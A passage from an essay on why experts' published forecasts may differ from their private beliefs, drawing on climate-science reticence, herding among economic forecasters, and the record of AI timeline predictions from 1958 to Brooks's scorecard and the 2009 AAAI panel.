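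I would not call this concealment, since the omission was printed above the numbers.

People can still use a total as a forecast when one part of it is held constant. Those who saw only the total could not have known that the scientists who produced it did not believe that part would stay constant.

### Least drama

Brysse and her co-authors, who include the three people who wrote the IPCC study, think the episode is part of a wider pattern that they call "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and distrust emotion, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. An ordinary fear of being wrong, or a habit of staying close to what colleagues say, would lead to errors in both directions, whereas a dislike of drama should push errors mostly toward understatement.

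Their evidence comes from comparing old predictions with what happened. In its 2001 report, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice shrank much faster than the models had simulated. Temperature rose about as predicted. In its first report, however, the IPCC overestimated both warming and sea-level rise.

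That list is short, and its items are not independent. The reviews that Brysse and colleagues rely on use much of the same data, so the same sea-level shortfall appears more than once. Climate researchers raised another objection on Science Feedback, a site where researchers review press coverage, when they assessed a newspaper article claiming that scientists had underestimated climate change. One of them agreed that polar ice was melting faster than expected but said that most other changes were unfolding essentially as expected. Oreskes and Oppenheimer nevertheless repeated the broader claim in 2019 in *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, a Scientific American article written with the philosopher Dale Jamieson.

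Besides, scientists whose prediction turns out too low may have believed it when they made it. To identify reticence, we need to know what they thought at the time, and the interviews help a little with that. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report". Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC reports, said that each report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. Both men spoke under their own names about what a group believed, and neither gave figures.

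Shanklin's explanation was the fear of crying wolf, which ozone researchers had reason to feel. In February 1992 NASA warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. Its scientists had measured high levels of the chlorine compound that destroys ozone. But the late winter was warm, the necessary clouds did not form, and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused NASA of causing panic for ideological reasons. A NASA spokesman promised that the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". An Arctic hole comparable to some Antarctic ones did open in 2011.

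NASA was right that a hole could develop, but it suffered for the warning anyway. Brysse and her co-authors know of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough. If they are right, experts who care about their reputations have a reason to make their estimates a little lower.

### Testing the bold forecast

Hansen did put a number on the ice. He supposed that the ice sheets would add 1 cm to sea level in the decade 2005–15 and that this contribution would double every decade. After nine decades the total in centimetres is

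1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 2⁹ − 1 = 511,

or about five metres by 2095. Half of it arrives in the last ten years. He admitted that he could not prove the doubling time, but was confident that it gave a far better estimate than a straight line.

Nearly everything depends on that doubling time, as a comparison with slower growth shows.

| Total since 2005, in cm | Doubling every 10 years | Doubling every 20 years | No growth |
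|---|---|---|---|
| By 2015 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| By 2025 | 3 | 2.4 | 2 |
| By 2045 | 15 | 7 | 4 |
| By 2095 | 511 | 52 | 9 |

The three forecasts stay within a centimetre of each other for the first twenty years, so the yearly rate is a better test than the total. Under Hansen's assumption, the ice sheets should have been adding nearly 1.8 mm a year to sea level by 2016–2020.

*Mass balance of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets from 1992 to 2020* (Otosaka, Shepherd and colleagues, 2023) combined 50 satellite-based estimates and found that the ice sheets lost 372 billion tonnes of ice a year in 2016–2020. Losing about 360 billion tonnes raises the sea by a millimetre, so the ice sheets were adding roughly 1 mm a year. Hansen had assumed about the same rate for the decade before, so the first doubling had not happened.

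The cautious assumption was also wrong. The IPCC's table, which GreenFacts reproduces, put each ice sheet's contribution to sea level rise in 1993–2003 at 0.21 mm a year, or about 0.4 mm for the two together. By 2016–2020 the rate was more than twice that. Some of the increase came from surface melting, which the IPCC had modelled, but the ice had clearly not carried on as before. The measured rate lies roughly midway between the two forecasts.

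Five years of data can't rule out faster growth later. Hansen argued in 2017 that snowfall makes the yearly balance too variable to reveal a trend, and proposed measuring instead how fast glaciers discharge ice at the edges. That is a reasonable measure, though he had used the satellite totals himself in 2007, when they were rising steeply. By then he was considering doubling times of 10 to 20 years, which he thought would bring several metres of sea level rise within 50 to 150 years. He also expected the sea ice around Antarctica to expand over the next few years. It recovered around 2020, then fell to record lows in 2022 and 2023.

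### Asking experts for probabilities

If the models can't be trusted and the bold guesses come from one person, an assessor can ask many experts for probabilities and test how well each expert estimates them. This method, called structured expert elicitation, is stricter than an ordinary survey. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) asked 22 ice-sheet specialists how much the ice sheets would add to sea-level rise, using a method developed by Roger Cooke, a co-author.

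Each expert first answers questions whose answers the organisers know or can look up. For every quantity, the expert gives a low number that the true value has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a middle number that it has an even chance of falling below, and a high number that it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. If an expert is well calibrated, then out of twenty true answers, about one should fall below the low number, nine between the low and middle numbers, nine between the middle and high numbers, and one above the high number.

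Suppose an overconfident expert gets four, six, six and four. The expert's first score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least that large. Here it is about 0.006, compared with 1 for a perfect match. The organisers multiply this score by a second one that rewards narrow ranges, so an expert can't earn a high weight just by giving very wide ranges. When they combine the experts' answers about the future, they weight each expert by this product, regardless of fame or seniority.

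Organisers also normally publish a list of the participants without showing who gave which answer, so an expert can give an unusual estimate without having to defend it in the newspapers.

For two degrees of warming above pre-industrial levels, the experts' combined median estimate was 26 cm of sea level rise from the ice sheets by 2100, with a 5 per cent chance of more than 81 cm. For five degrees, the figures were 51 cm and 178 cm. Adding the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of smaller glaciers brought the median total for five degrees to about 1.1 metres, with a 5 per cent chance of more than two metres.

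These answers bear directly on the lawyer's question. Under strong warming, the experts' combined median was close to what Hansen had said in court, but his five metres lay far outside their range. Although the experts answered anonymously, their answers don't establish what glaciologists thought in 2006, because many of them may have changed their minds after thirteen years of new observations and models.

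Cooke's method has limits too. Someone who is good at estimating known quantities about ice may be no better than others at predicting what the ice sheets will do by 2100, when conditions will be unlike any the experts have observed. Weighting the experts also does little to correct an error they all share because they have read the same papers.

The IPCC used the results in its 2021 report. For very high emissions it gave a likely rise of 63 to 101 cm by 2100, based on processes it could assess with at least medium confidence. It said separately, with "low confidence", that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out. The higher figure drew on the elicitation and on a model of collapsing ice cliffs. Reporting it separately was close to what both Curry and O'Reilly's team had recommended, and it let the IPCC mention a danger without claiming to have established it.

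### Collapsing ice cliffs

When a floating ice shelf breaks up, it can leave an ice cliff at the water's edge. If the cliff is tall enough, it may collapse under its own weight and expose another behind it, and the process can repeat inland. *Contribution of Antarctica to past and future sea-level rise* (DeConto and Pollard, 2016) included this process in a model and found that Antarctica alone could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100.

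Some glaciologists openly doubted the danger. Mauri Pelto of Nichols College, who reviewed a magazine article about it for Science Feedback, objected that the article ignored how unusual the mechanism is today along the coasts of Antarctica and Greenland.

In 2024 Mathieu Morlighem of Dartmouth College and his colleagues used three computer models to test whether Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica would begin a runaway retreat if it lost its floating ice. They found no such retreat this century. When they forced the glacier back to expose a taller cliff, the ice behind it flowed faster and thinned, which steadied the cliff. SciTechDaily's *Rethinking the "Doomsday Glacier"* (2024), which carries the college's account, reports that they concluded a rapid collapse of Thwaites this century is highly unlikely.

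Morlighem was concerned about the harm overestimates can do. Planners often look at the highest projections when deciding whether to build sea walls or move people away from the coast, and he told SciTechDaily that such projections "are actually changing people's lives". He also said he was not calling Antarctica safe, since all his team's projections showed the ice sheet retreating rapidly.

Glaciologists no longer seem reluctant to draw alarming conclusions, either. Stokes, Bamber and colleagues (2025), in *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets*, argue that even present warming, if it lasts, will probably raise sea level by several metres. They expect this to take centuries, so their conclusion is compatible with Morlighem's result for Thwaites.

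## Economic forecasters with and without their names

We can check economic forecasts much sooner than forecasts of, say, the sea level in 2100. An economist who forecasts next year's growth in December gets the answer about thirteen months later, when the government publishes its first figure. Economists have made such forecasts for decades, in several surveys at once. Business Week and the Wall Street Journal printed the forecasters' names with their forecasts. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has run since 1968 according to the post *The track record of survey-based macroeconomic forecasting*, identifies them only by a code. We can therefore compare named forecasts with anonymous ones, check both against what happened, and get some idea of how much a forecaster's reputation affects the forecast.

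Professional forecasters have reasons to publish numbers that differ from their honest estimates. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) start from the idea that accuracy is rewarded, so forecasters might be expected to report everything they know. But employers also pay for publicity, and forecasters have careers to protect. The desire for publicity makes forecasts differ more, while career concerns usually make them more alike.

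### Herding and standing apart

David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein published the best-known model of reputational herding in 1990. In their model, employers can't tell able forecasters from poor ones. Able forecasters tend to see the same thing because each sees part of the truth, while each poor forecaster picks up different noise. An employer who sees two forecasters agree will therefore think better of both. This gives a forecaster who privately doubts the consensus a reason to repeat it anyway.

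Forecasters may also move toward the consensus because they think their colleagues know something they don't, which is how an information cascade starts. Moving for this reason can make a forecast more accurate, whereas copying others to look well informed makes it less accurate.

Laster, Bennett and Geoum modelled the opposite incentive in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*. In their model, forecasters lose pay in proportion to the square of their error, but those who name exactly the right figure split a bonus. Forecasters all give the same number if employers care only about accuracy, but if employers care only about publicity, the share of forecasters choosing each figure matches the probability that it is right.

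Suppose fifty forecasters compete for a prize that is split equally among those who are right. They all believe growth has a 40 per cent chance of being 2 per cent, a 20 per cent chance each of being 1 or 3 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance each of being 0 or 4 per cent. Twenty will say 2 per cent, ten will say 1, ten will say 3, and five will choose each of the extremes. A forecaster who says 2 per cent has a 40 per cent chance of winning a twentieth of the prize, while one who says 4 per cent has a 10 per cent chance of winning a fifth. Both can expect a fiftieth of the prize, so nobody gains by switching. A newspaper would report that the profession was deeply divided, even though all fifty forecasters hold the same beliefs about growth.

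The most accurate forecasters won modest prizes. The newsletter Blue Chip Economic Indicators held an annual dinner for its winner, and the Wall Street Journal ran a separate article on its own. When Lawrence Meyer was being considered for the Federal Reserve Board in 1996, newspapers noted that his firm had twice ranked first in Blue Chip. Reporters had little reason to embarrass the forecasters who did worst, since those firms might stop taking part in the surveys.

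Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, likewise found that a winner-take-all contest makes forecasts "excessively differentiated". They compared this with a theory in which forecasters want to seem well informed. If the audience takes the forecasts at face value, forecasters shade them toward what everyone expected beforehand. If the audience sees through the shading, the forecasts are vague but not biased.

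### A worked example

A simple formula shows how these motives could change a published number. It is an illustration and not an estimate from data. Suppose a forecaster chooses the number that makes this sum as small as possible:

(f − x)² + λ(f − c)²

Here f is the forecast she publishes, x is her private estimate, and c is the consensus. The first term is the cost of departing from what she believes, and the second is the cost of departing from the crowd. The weight λ (lambda) says how much the crowd matters to her compared with her own estimate. Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives 2(f − x) + 2λ(f − c) = 0, and therefore

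f = (x + λc)/(1 + λ).

If λ is zero she publishes what she believes. Suppose she privately expects growth of 1 per cent and the consensus is 3 per cent. With λ = 1 she publishes (1 + 3)/2 = 2 per cent, halfway to the crowd. A negative λ means that she gains by standing apart. With λ = −0.2 she publishes (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 per cent, which is further from the consensus than her own estimate. (If λ were −1 or lower the formula would break down, because the sum would have no minimum.)

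Herding of this kind does not always distort the average. If three forecasters privately expect 1, 3 and 5 per cent, and all herd toward their own average with λ = 1, they publish 2, 3 and 4 per cent. The average is still 3, but the disagreement looks half as large as it is. If they instead herd toward an outside figure, such as a famous colleague's 6 per cent, they publish 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5, which also raises the average to 4.5.

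### Who strays from the consensus

Laster and colleagues tested their model on 1,197 forecasts of US growth that 129 firms gave between 1976 and 1995 to Blue Chip, a newsletter that named the firms. Large industrial companies use forecasts mainly for their own planning, so they should want accuracy, while a small consultancy needs clients to have heard of it. The industrial companies' forecasts differed from the consensus by an average of 0.37 percentage points, and the independent forecasters' by 0.82. The effect was clear, but the type of employer explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far forecasts strayed from the consensus.

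A forecaster's type of employer explained less than one per cent of the variation in whether forecasts were above or below the consensus. Independent forecasters departed from the consensus in both directions, as the contest model implies. Where employers have a stake in the outcome, though, forecasts can lean toward the result that benefits them. Takatoshi Ito found in 1990 that economists at Japanese exporters leaned toward a weaker yen and those at importers toward a stronger one.

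Forecasts that strayed from the consensus were seldom more accurate. Of 38 firms with long records, only one beat the Blue Chip consensus over the whole period. Four beat it in the first decade, but none of those four did so again in the second. Since the consensus barely changed from month to month, any of them could have copied it and done better.

Overconfidence might explain why they didn't. Tilman Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann studied forecasts of the interest rate on US Treasury bills and found that a forecaster who went 10 basis points (a tenth of a percentage point) above the previous month's consensus could expect her error to shift 5.6 to 7.9 basis points to the high side. The best forecast was therefore only about 2 to 4 basis points above the consensus. If forecasters had known this and exaggerated on purpose, λ in the formula would be between −0.56 and −0.79. But a forecaster who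 reported her honest view and trusted her own judgement too much would produce the same numbers with λ at zero. Ehrbeck and Waldmann preferred the psychological explanation, because forecasters who stray make larger errors and also look like the weaker members of their profession. Laster and colleagues answered that forecasters win a reputation by being right when others are wrong, rather than by resembling good forecasters. *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2018) further supports the psychological explanation with evidence that individual forecasters typically over-react to news.

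Overconfidence alone doesn't explain why independents stray more than twice as far as industrial economists, unless overconfident people are more likely to set up on their own, which seems quite plausible. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, came close to testing this with the Wall Street Journal's panel, which lists members by name and employer. Between 1982 and 2002, economists whose firms bore their own names strayed 13 to 22 basis points further from the average interest-rate forecast than others did, and about 1.7 yen further when forecasting the dollar's value in yen. There were also differences between industries, but these were no longer statistically significant once the analysis gave each economist a separate baseline. Panel members changed industries only occasionally, so it is hard to tell whether their jobs made them bold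 or they chose those jobs because they were already bold.

### Experience, with and without names

If a forecaster cares only about accuracy, her age shouldn't affect how far her forecasts are from her colleagues'. But if she also cares about her reputation, it might, because the value of a reputation changes with age. A young economist might try for one spectacular success and then play safe, or might stay close to the consensus until her reputation could survive a mistake. In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont (2002) examined which happens. The University of Chicago Magazine describes his sample as Business Week's year-end forecasts of unemployment, output and consumer prices from 1971 to 1992, from 118 economists and 15 econometric models. For each forecast, he measured the distance from the average of all the others, then tested whether this distance grew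 with the forecaster's time in the survey.

Lamont found that forecasters became more radical as they grew older and more established, and because radical forecasts were generally less accurate, their accuracy declined too. Economists who owned their firms also made more radical forecasts. Mitchell and Pearce report, however, that age had no significant effect on forecasts that came from econometric models, which fits the idea that older forecasters were using a freedom they don't have when a model's equations produce the forecast. They also report that the decline in accuracy disappeared once Lamont allowed for self-employment, so the older economists' poor record may have come largely from those who owned their firms.

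If reputation causes this pattern, it should disappear when readers can't see who made each forecast. Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated the test on that survey, which is anonymous, and his results contradicted Lamont's. Stark thought a difference in method between the two surveys suggested a broader theory that could explain both results. Anonymity is the obvious candidate for that difference, since economists can't build a reputation on unusual forecasts that are identified only by a code number.

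This is the closest thing in economics to a comparison of public and private views, but the two surveys include different people. The anonymous survey also mixes public and private predictions, and a busy economist may well send it the number her firm has already given to clients. Anonymity would then hide who made the forecast without making it more candid.

A later study, Pons-Novell's *Strategic bias, herding behaviour and economic forecasts* (2003), found no effect of age on unemployment forecasts in the Livingston survey, whose data don't identify respondents by name. That agrees with Stark. But Mitchell and Pearce, also in a later study, found no sign that the named economists of the Wall Street Journal grew bolder either. Those economists moved slightly toward the average, by about 4 basis points over ten years.

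| Survey | Names published? | Did forecasters grow bolder with experience? |
|---|---|---|
| Business Week (Lamont) | Yes | Yes |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters (Stark) | No | No, contradicting Lamont |
| Livingston (Pons-Novell) | No | No |
| Wall Street Journal (Mitchell and Pearce) | Yes | No, slightly less bold |

Every row except the last fits the idea that publishing forecasters' names changes their forecasts. The last row may differ because the Journal's economists were forecasting interest and exchange rates. Laster and colleagues had guessed that forecasters would care more about accuracy when investors could act directly on the number. People who made extreme and wrong forecasts may also have left the panel to avoid embarrassment, which would make the veterans' forecasts look less extreme. Still, Lamont's age effect did not hold in another survey that named its forecasters,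 so it would be rash to rely on it much, while the finding about owners of firms has held up better.

Pons-Novell also found that forecasts in the Livingston survey differed by type of employer, much as they did in Blue Chip. This counts against the view that publicity causes the differences, because Livingston responses are anonymous. Respondents may have reused their public forecasts, or independent economists may actually hold different views. Comparing the same economist's named and anonymous forecasts for the same quarter would help to show which explanation is right, but none of these four studies does that.

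### What a bold forecast costs

Economists have better evidence about the penalty for boldness from security analysts, who forecast company earnings for brokerage houses. Researchers can see each analyst's forecasts and whether the analyst later loses the job. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that brokerages were more likely to dismiss inexperienced analysts than experienced ones for inaccurate forecasts. Brokerages were also more likely to dismiss inexperienced analysts for bold forecasts, meaning those that disagreed with other analysts' forecasts, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

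Junior analysts behaved as if they knew this. They stayed closer to the consensus, revised their forecasts more often, and were less likely to issue them early. Waiting makes it easier to follow the consensus, because an analyst can see other forecasts first.

Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, also found that analysts were more likely to be bold if they had more experience, a better record, or a job at a larger brokerage. But in their data, bold earnings forecasts were more accurate than herding ones, the reverse of Lamont's result. The results probably differ because an analyst who has studied one company closely may know something others missed, whereas economists forecasting national growth mostly work from the same official statistics. A forecast far from the consensus deserves more attention when its author plausibly has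 information that others lack.

The same person may herd at one time and take risks at another. Yin and Zhang, in *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, used data from 1991 to 2007 and treated analysts as contestants for promotion and for places on "All-star" lists. Analysts who were behind partway through a contest were more likely than the leaders to become bolder for the rest of it, especially if they were inexperienced. This suggests that inexperienced analysts aren't timid by nature, since they take risks once they have less to lose. It also somewhat favors the strategic explanation over the psychological one, because we wouldn't expect overconfidence to rise in people who have just learned that they are losing.

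Employers may prefer errors in one direction. Hong and Kubik found in *Analyzing the Analysts* that analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus made better career moves than equally accurate colleagues. Career moves depended more on optimism and less on accuracy for analysts who covered shares their brokerage was underwriting. The same shift occurred across the industry during the stock market mania of the late 1990s.

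### Forecasts that nobody scores

Some of this should apply to people who forecast new technologies. Their public forecasts can be too conventional or too bold, depending on what their employers reward, so no single correction will recover what they privately expect. A junior researcher whose boss dislikes eccentric claims has much the same reason as a junior analyst to stay near the consensus, while a consultant who needs to be noticed has a reason to depart from it. Readers of a signed forecast should consider the forecaster's job as well as their expertise.

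But economists' forecasts are eventually checked against outcomes, which limits how far they can stray from what the forecasters believe. A 25-year-old who predicts a technology for 2070 may have retired by the time anyone can check. The formula can represent this with a small weight on the first term. If the weight is 0.1 and λ is 1, a forecaster who privately expects 1 per cent when the consensus is 3 now publishes (0.1 × 1 + 3)/1.1, or about 2.8 per cent, so her own view barely affects her forecast. If λ is −0.2, the sum has no minimum, and she gains by exaggerating without limit. In practice she would stop somewhere, out of honesty or fear of ridicule, but not because she expected anyone to score her forecast.

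The competition for publicity also changes when forecasters predict a single distant event. In the model of Laster and colleagues, a bold forecaster must occasionally be right to receive the bonus. They also mention a "Rolodex hypothesis", that journalists keep the phone numbers of a reliable optimist and a reliable pessimist and call them whenever a story needs one, whatever their record. With a single distant event there is no record to check, so this seems the more likely way for a technology forecaster to become well known. Such a person would be consistently early or consistently late, unlike Blue Chip's independents, who scattered on both sides.

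We also can't assume that averaging forecasts of when AGI will arrive will correct their errors. The economists' consensus did well partly because forecasters had long experience of how much growth varies, and anyone could see when a likely outcome was missing from the forecasts. Nobody has comparable experience of the arrival of AGI, so an error that most forecasters share would remain in the average, as it would among the ice-sheet experts.

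We also learn little about reticence from these studies, because everyone in them produced forecasts as part of their job and gave a number. A scientist who follows the published-evidence norm can decline to answer, and we can't tell from data on shaded forecasts how many people with unusual views did so.

Finally, everyone in the Blue Chip survey was forecasting the same thing. Laster and colleagues scored the forecasts for 1986 against one figure, which the Commerce Department released in January 1987. No office publishes such a figure for AGI, so forecasters who want to stay close to their colleagues can give the same date but mean a weaker machine. Forecasters who have missed a date can say they meant a different machine from the one that now exists.

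## AI researchers after the failed predictions, 1958 to 2017

The founders of AI made predictions ten or twenty years ahead, so their errors took much longer to emerge than those in an economist's growth forecast, which can be checked within about a year. By the time the predictions failed, a whole field had grown up around them. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation.

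IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 39 years after the chess forecast. Russell told Ford that Deep Blue was basically a demonstration of algorithms designed thirty years earlier, gradually improved and run on ever more powerful machines. If he is right, Simon and Newell were roughly right about when the ideas would exist, but it took four times as long as they expected for a machine to win with them. Simon's 1965 forecast was much further off, since no machine in 1985 could do more than a small fraction of the work people do.

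The early programs did well on small problems but failed on larger ones. With about 30 legal moves in each chess position, a program has to consider 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences to look four moves ahead, and 30⁸, or about 656 billion, to look eight ahead. James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, emphasized this "combinatorial explosion" when Britain's Science Research Council asked him to assess the field. He concluded in his 1973 report that no part of AI had yet had the major impact its researchers had promised. The council then withdrew its support for AI at all but a few universities. The US military's research agency also cut its spending on AI in the mid-1970s, partly because Congress wanted it to pay only for work with a direct military use.

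Simon and Newell did not suffer much for their forecasts. They shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 1975, and Simon won a Nobel prize in 1978. Most of those who lost grants were other researchers, many of whom had predicted nothing. The best argument for caution in AI forecasting is that a famous scientist's failed forecast can harm colleagues who never agreed with it. Those colleagues therefore have good reason to object when somebody makes another one.

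In the 1960s, though, the sceptics were the ones who suffered for their views. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in 1965 that AI researchers were mistaking early successes for steady progress, later said that his AI colleagues at MIT hadn't dared to be seen having lunch with him. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, included his criticism among five case studies, along with the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field got its name. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and have poor judgement about AI timelines. If Dreyfus remembered correctly, social pressure in the field favoured optimism before the funding cuts and caution after them, so we can't assume that it always makes experts understate what they expect.

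### Ninety-five forecasts

A few famous mistakes might be unrepresentative. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions by experts and non-experts of when AI would arrive. They found that the experts contradicted each other considerably, and that both groups most often predicted AI was 15 to 25 years away. They could not distinguish the experts' forecasts from those of non-experts, or from older forecasts that had already failed.

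Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to the way they had built and read a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the main clue was that the public dataset doesn't divide people into experts and non-experts. We therefore can't cite the study to show that AI researchers know no more about timelines than anyone else. They may or may not know more, but they disagree with each other, so many of them must be wrong.

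A bigger problem for judging what experts privately think is that the sample consists mostly of people who chose to publish a date. Someone who expects AI in twenty years has more reason to do that than someone who expects it in two hundred. When Donald Michie polled computer scientists in the early 1970s, he reached about ten times as many people as had made the well-known early forecasts, and most respondents seem to have expected human-level AI to take more than forty years. Armstrong and Sotala apparently counted his whole poll as one prediction. The field's reputation for wild optimism may therefore come from a vocal minority, while most researchers were more cautious and, so far as we can tell, closer to the truth.

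### Rodney Brooks and his scorecard

Rodney Brooks, who told Ford that AGI had an even chance of arriving by 2200, became a graduate student in AI in January 1976, in the middle of the slump. In 2017 he published one of the best-known attacks on confident dates, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, in MIT Technology Review. He thought people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and the 1980s and were doing so again, but were probably underestimating it in the long term.

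One of the sins Brooks lists is assuming that exponential growth will continue. When he ran MIT's AI laboratory, he liked to show sponsors how much music an iPod costing up to $400 could hold. The figure rose from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. If it had kept doubling every year, it would have reached about 160,000 by 2017, but the top iPhone that year held 256. Once a device could hold anybody's music, there was no reason to keep adding memory. Brooks thought deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, was a similar case of sudden improvement. In his view it was an isolated success that took thirty years to achieve, and there was no law for predicting when the next one would come.

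He was right that such trends can stop, but that doesn't help predict when a particular one will, and deep learning went on improving for years after he wrote. He also warned against assuming that a program that does one thing well can do whatever a person with that skill could do. A program that labelled a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" could not answer whether a person can eat a Frisbee. This was true in 2017, but ordinary chatbots could answer the question a few years later.

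Brooks also complained that pundits take no responsibility for being right or wrong. So on 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. For most, he gave a year before which the event would not happen, and for some, a year by which it would. He reasoned that an invention is a long way off if nobody has demonstrated it in a laboratory, or if it exists only as a prototype, and that even finished technology spreads slowly. For example, engineers defined a new addressing system for the internet in 1996, and he would have expected everyone to be using it by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 it carried at most about a fifth of traffic.

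Brooks wrote that his predictions had "held up pretty well" and that where he erred, he was usually too optimistic (Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*). At Davos in 2015, for example, he foresaw an explosion of home robots that would help old people on and off the toilet and into the bath (Carter (2015), *Artificial intelligence future wows Davos elite*). In 2018 he predicted that robots able to do several such tasks would not arrive before 2028. In mid-2026 he wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that nobody had reliably demonstrated even one of these tasks.

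Few people who argue about AI in public have opened their predictions to as much checking as Brooks has. But his scoring is more lenient than it looks, because a prediction that something will happen "no earlier than" 2028 counts as correct if it happens in 2029, in 2090 or never. He now thinks his dates for people on Mars were "wildly optimistic", but he still expects to mark them as "not wrong" when those years arrive.

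He also gives himself credit for predicting that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, did become the next big thing in 2023, but they are a form of deep learning, and he admits he had no idea it would be them. In January 2024 he warned that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner" (Los Angeles Times, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, 2024). Spending on AI has since risen steeply.

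Brooks has watched people deploy machines in streets, homes and factories for fifty years, and his record is most informative about how fast that happens. He says that research ideas, hype and deployment move at very different speeds. Nobody can yet score his predictions closest to AGI, such as his forecast that no robot will seem as intelligent as a dog before 2048.

### The panel at Asilomar

By the 2000s many AI researchers preferred to work on specific problems, such as recognising speech, and to leave human-level AI to others. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main learned society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists the panel's 25 members, who included Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Barbara Grosz. According to AAAI, they were to consider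 the "nature and timing of potential AI successes", including the prospect of machines that equal or surpass people. They talked by e-mail and telephone for several months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the interim report by the panel's chairs, gives no date or probability for human-level AI. The panel was sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design more intelligent computers, and about people losing control of intelligent machines on a large scale. One of its groups suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and why scientists were comfortable. Some members wanted more research to define an intelligence explosion properly, which the chairs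 thought would help show how likely one was.

It is odd to reassure the public that something is unlikely while asking for the research that would show how likely it is. "Low likelihood" is a forecast, and by the published-evidence norm it needed as much support as a prediction of AGI by 2030. Horvitz and Selman gave hardly any beyond the field's "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", which AI scientists called somewhat disappointing. Horvitz and Selman also contrasted the experts with "futurists and science-fiction authors", much as the anatomists Gieryn studied set themselves apart from phrenologists. A graduate student reading this in 2009 would have understood that it was better to be counted among the experts.

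This does not show that anyone on the panel was hiding a belief. Most members probably meant what the chairs wrote. They were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and loss of control, but people can doubt both and still expect human-level AI one day. A Stanford panel took a similar line in 2016. It found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", as quoted in Stanford's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)*, and thought machines with long-term goals of their own were unlikely in the near future.

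People who did talk about AGI in those years remember being scorned. Shane Legg, who founded the AI company DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, told the journalist Will Douglas Heaven in 2020 that people who talked about AGI in the early 2000s were seen as part of the lunatic fringe. Even in 2010, he said, he and his co-founders met "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling at conferences". Hassabis has recalled that few academics or investors took the goal seriously. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that people thought the founders were insane when they announced in 2015 that they would work on AGI. He also said that an eminent scientist at a large industrial laboratory had privately messaged reporters, urging them not to take OpenAI seriously.

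These are recollections from people with an interest in the story, because investors like far-sighted founders, and a founder whom everybody mocked looks more far-sighted than one whom half the field agreed with. Altman did not name the scientist, so nobody can ask for the other side. But three people from two rival companies tell much the same story, and it fits the tone of the 2009 report, so some scorn seems very likely. We know less about whether it kept anyone quiet. It did not silence Legg, whose blog forecasts at the time put human-level AI at around 2028.

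### Russell at Davos

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell gives a more precise account of how answering can backfire. In January 2015 he took part in a session on AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos, held under the Chatham House rule, which allows people to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it. Someone asked when superintelligent AI would arrive. Russell said he was speaking strictly off the record and answered that it would probably be within the lifetime of his children. Less than two hours later, by his account, The Daily Telegraph had published the prediction under his name, with pictures of Terminator robots and a headline about sociopathic robots overrunning the human race within a generation.

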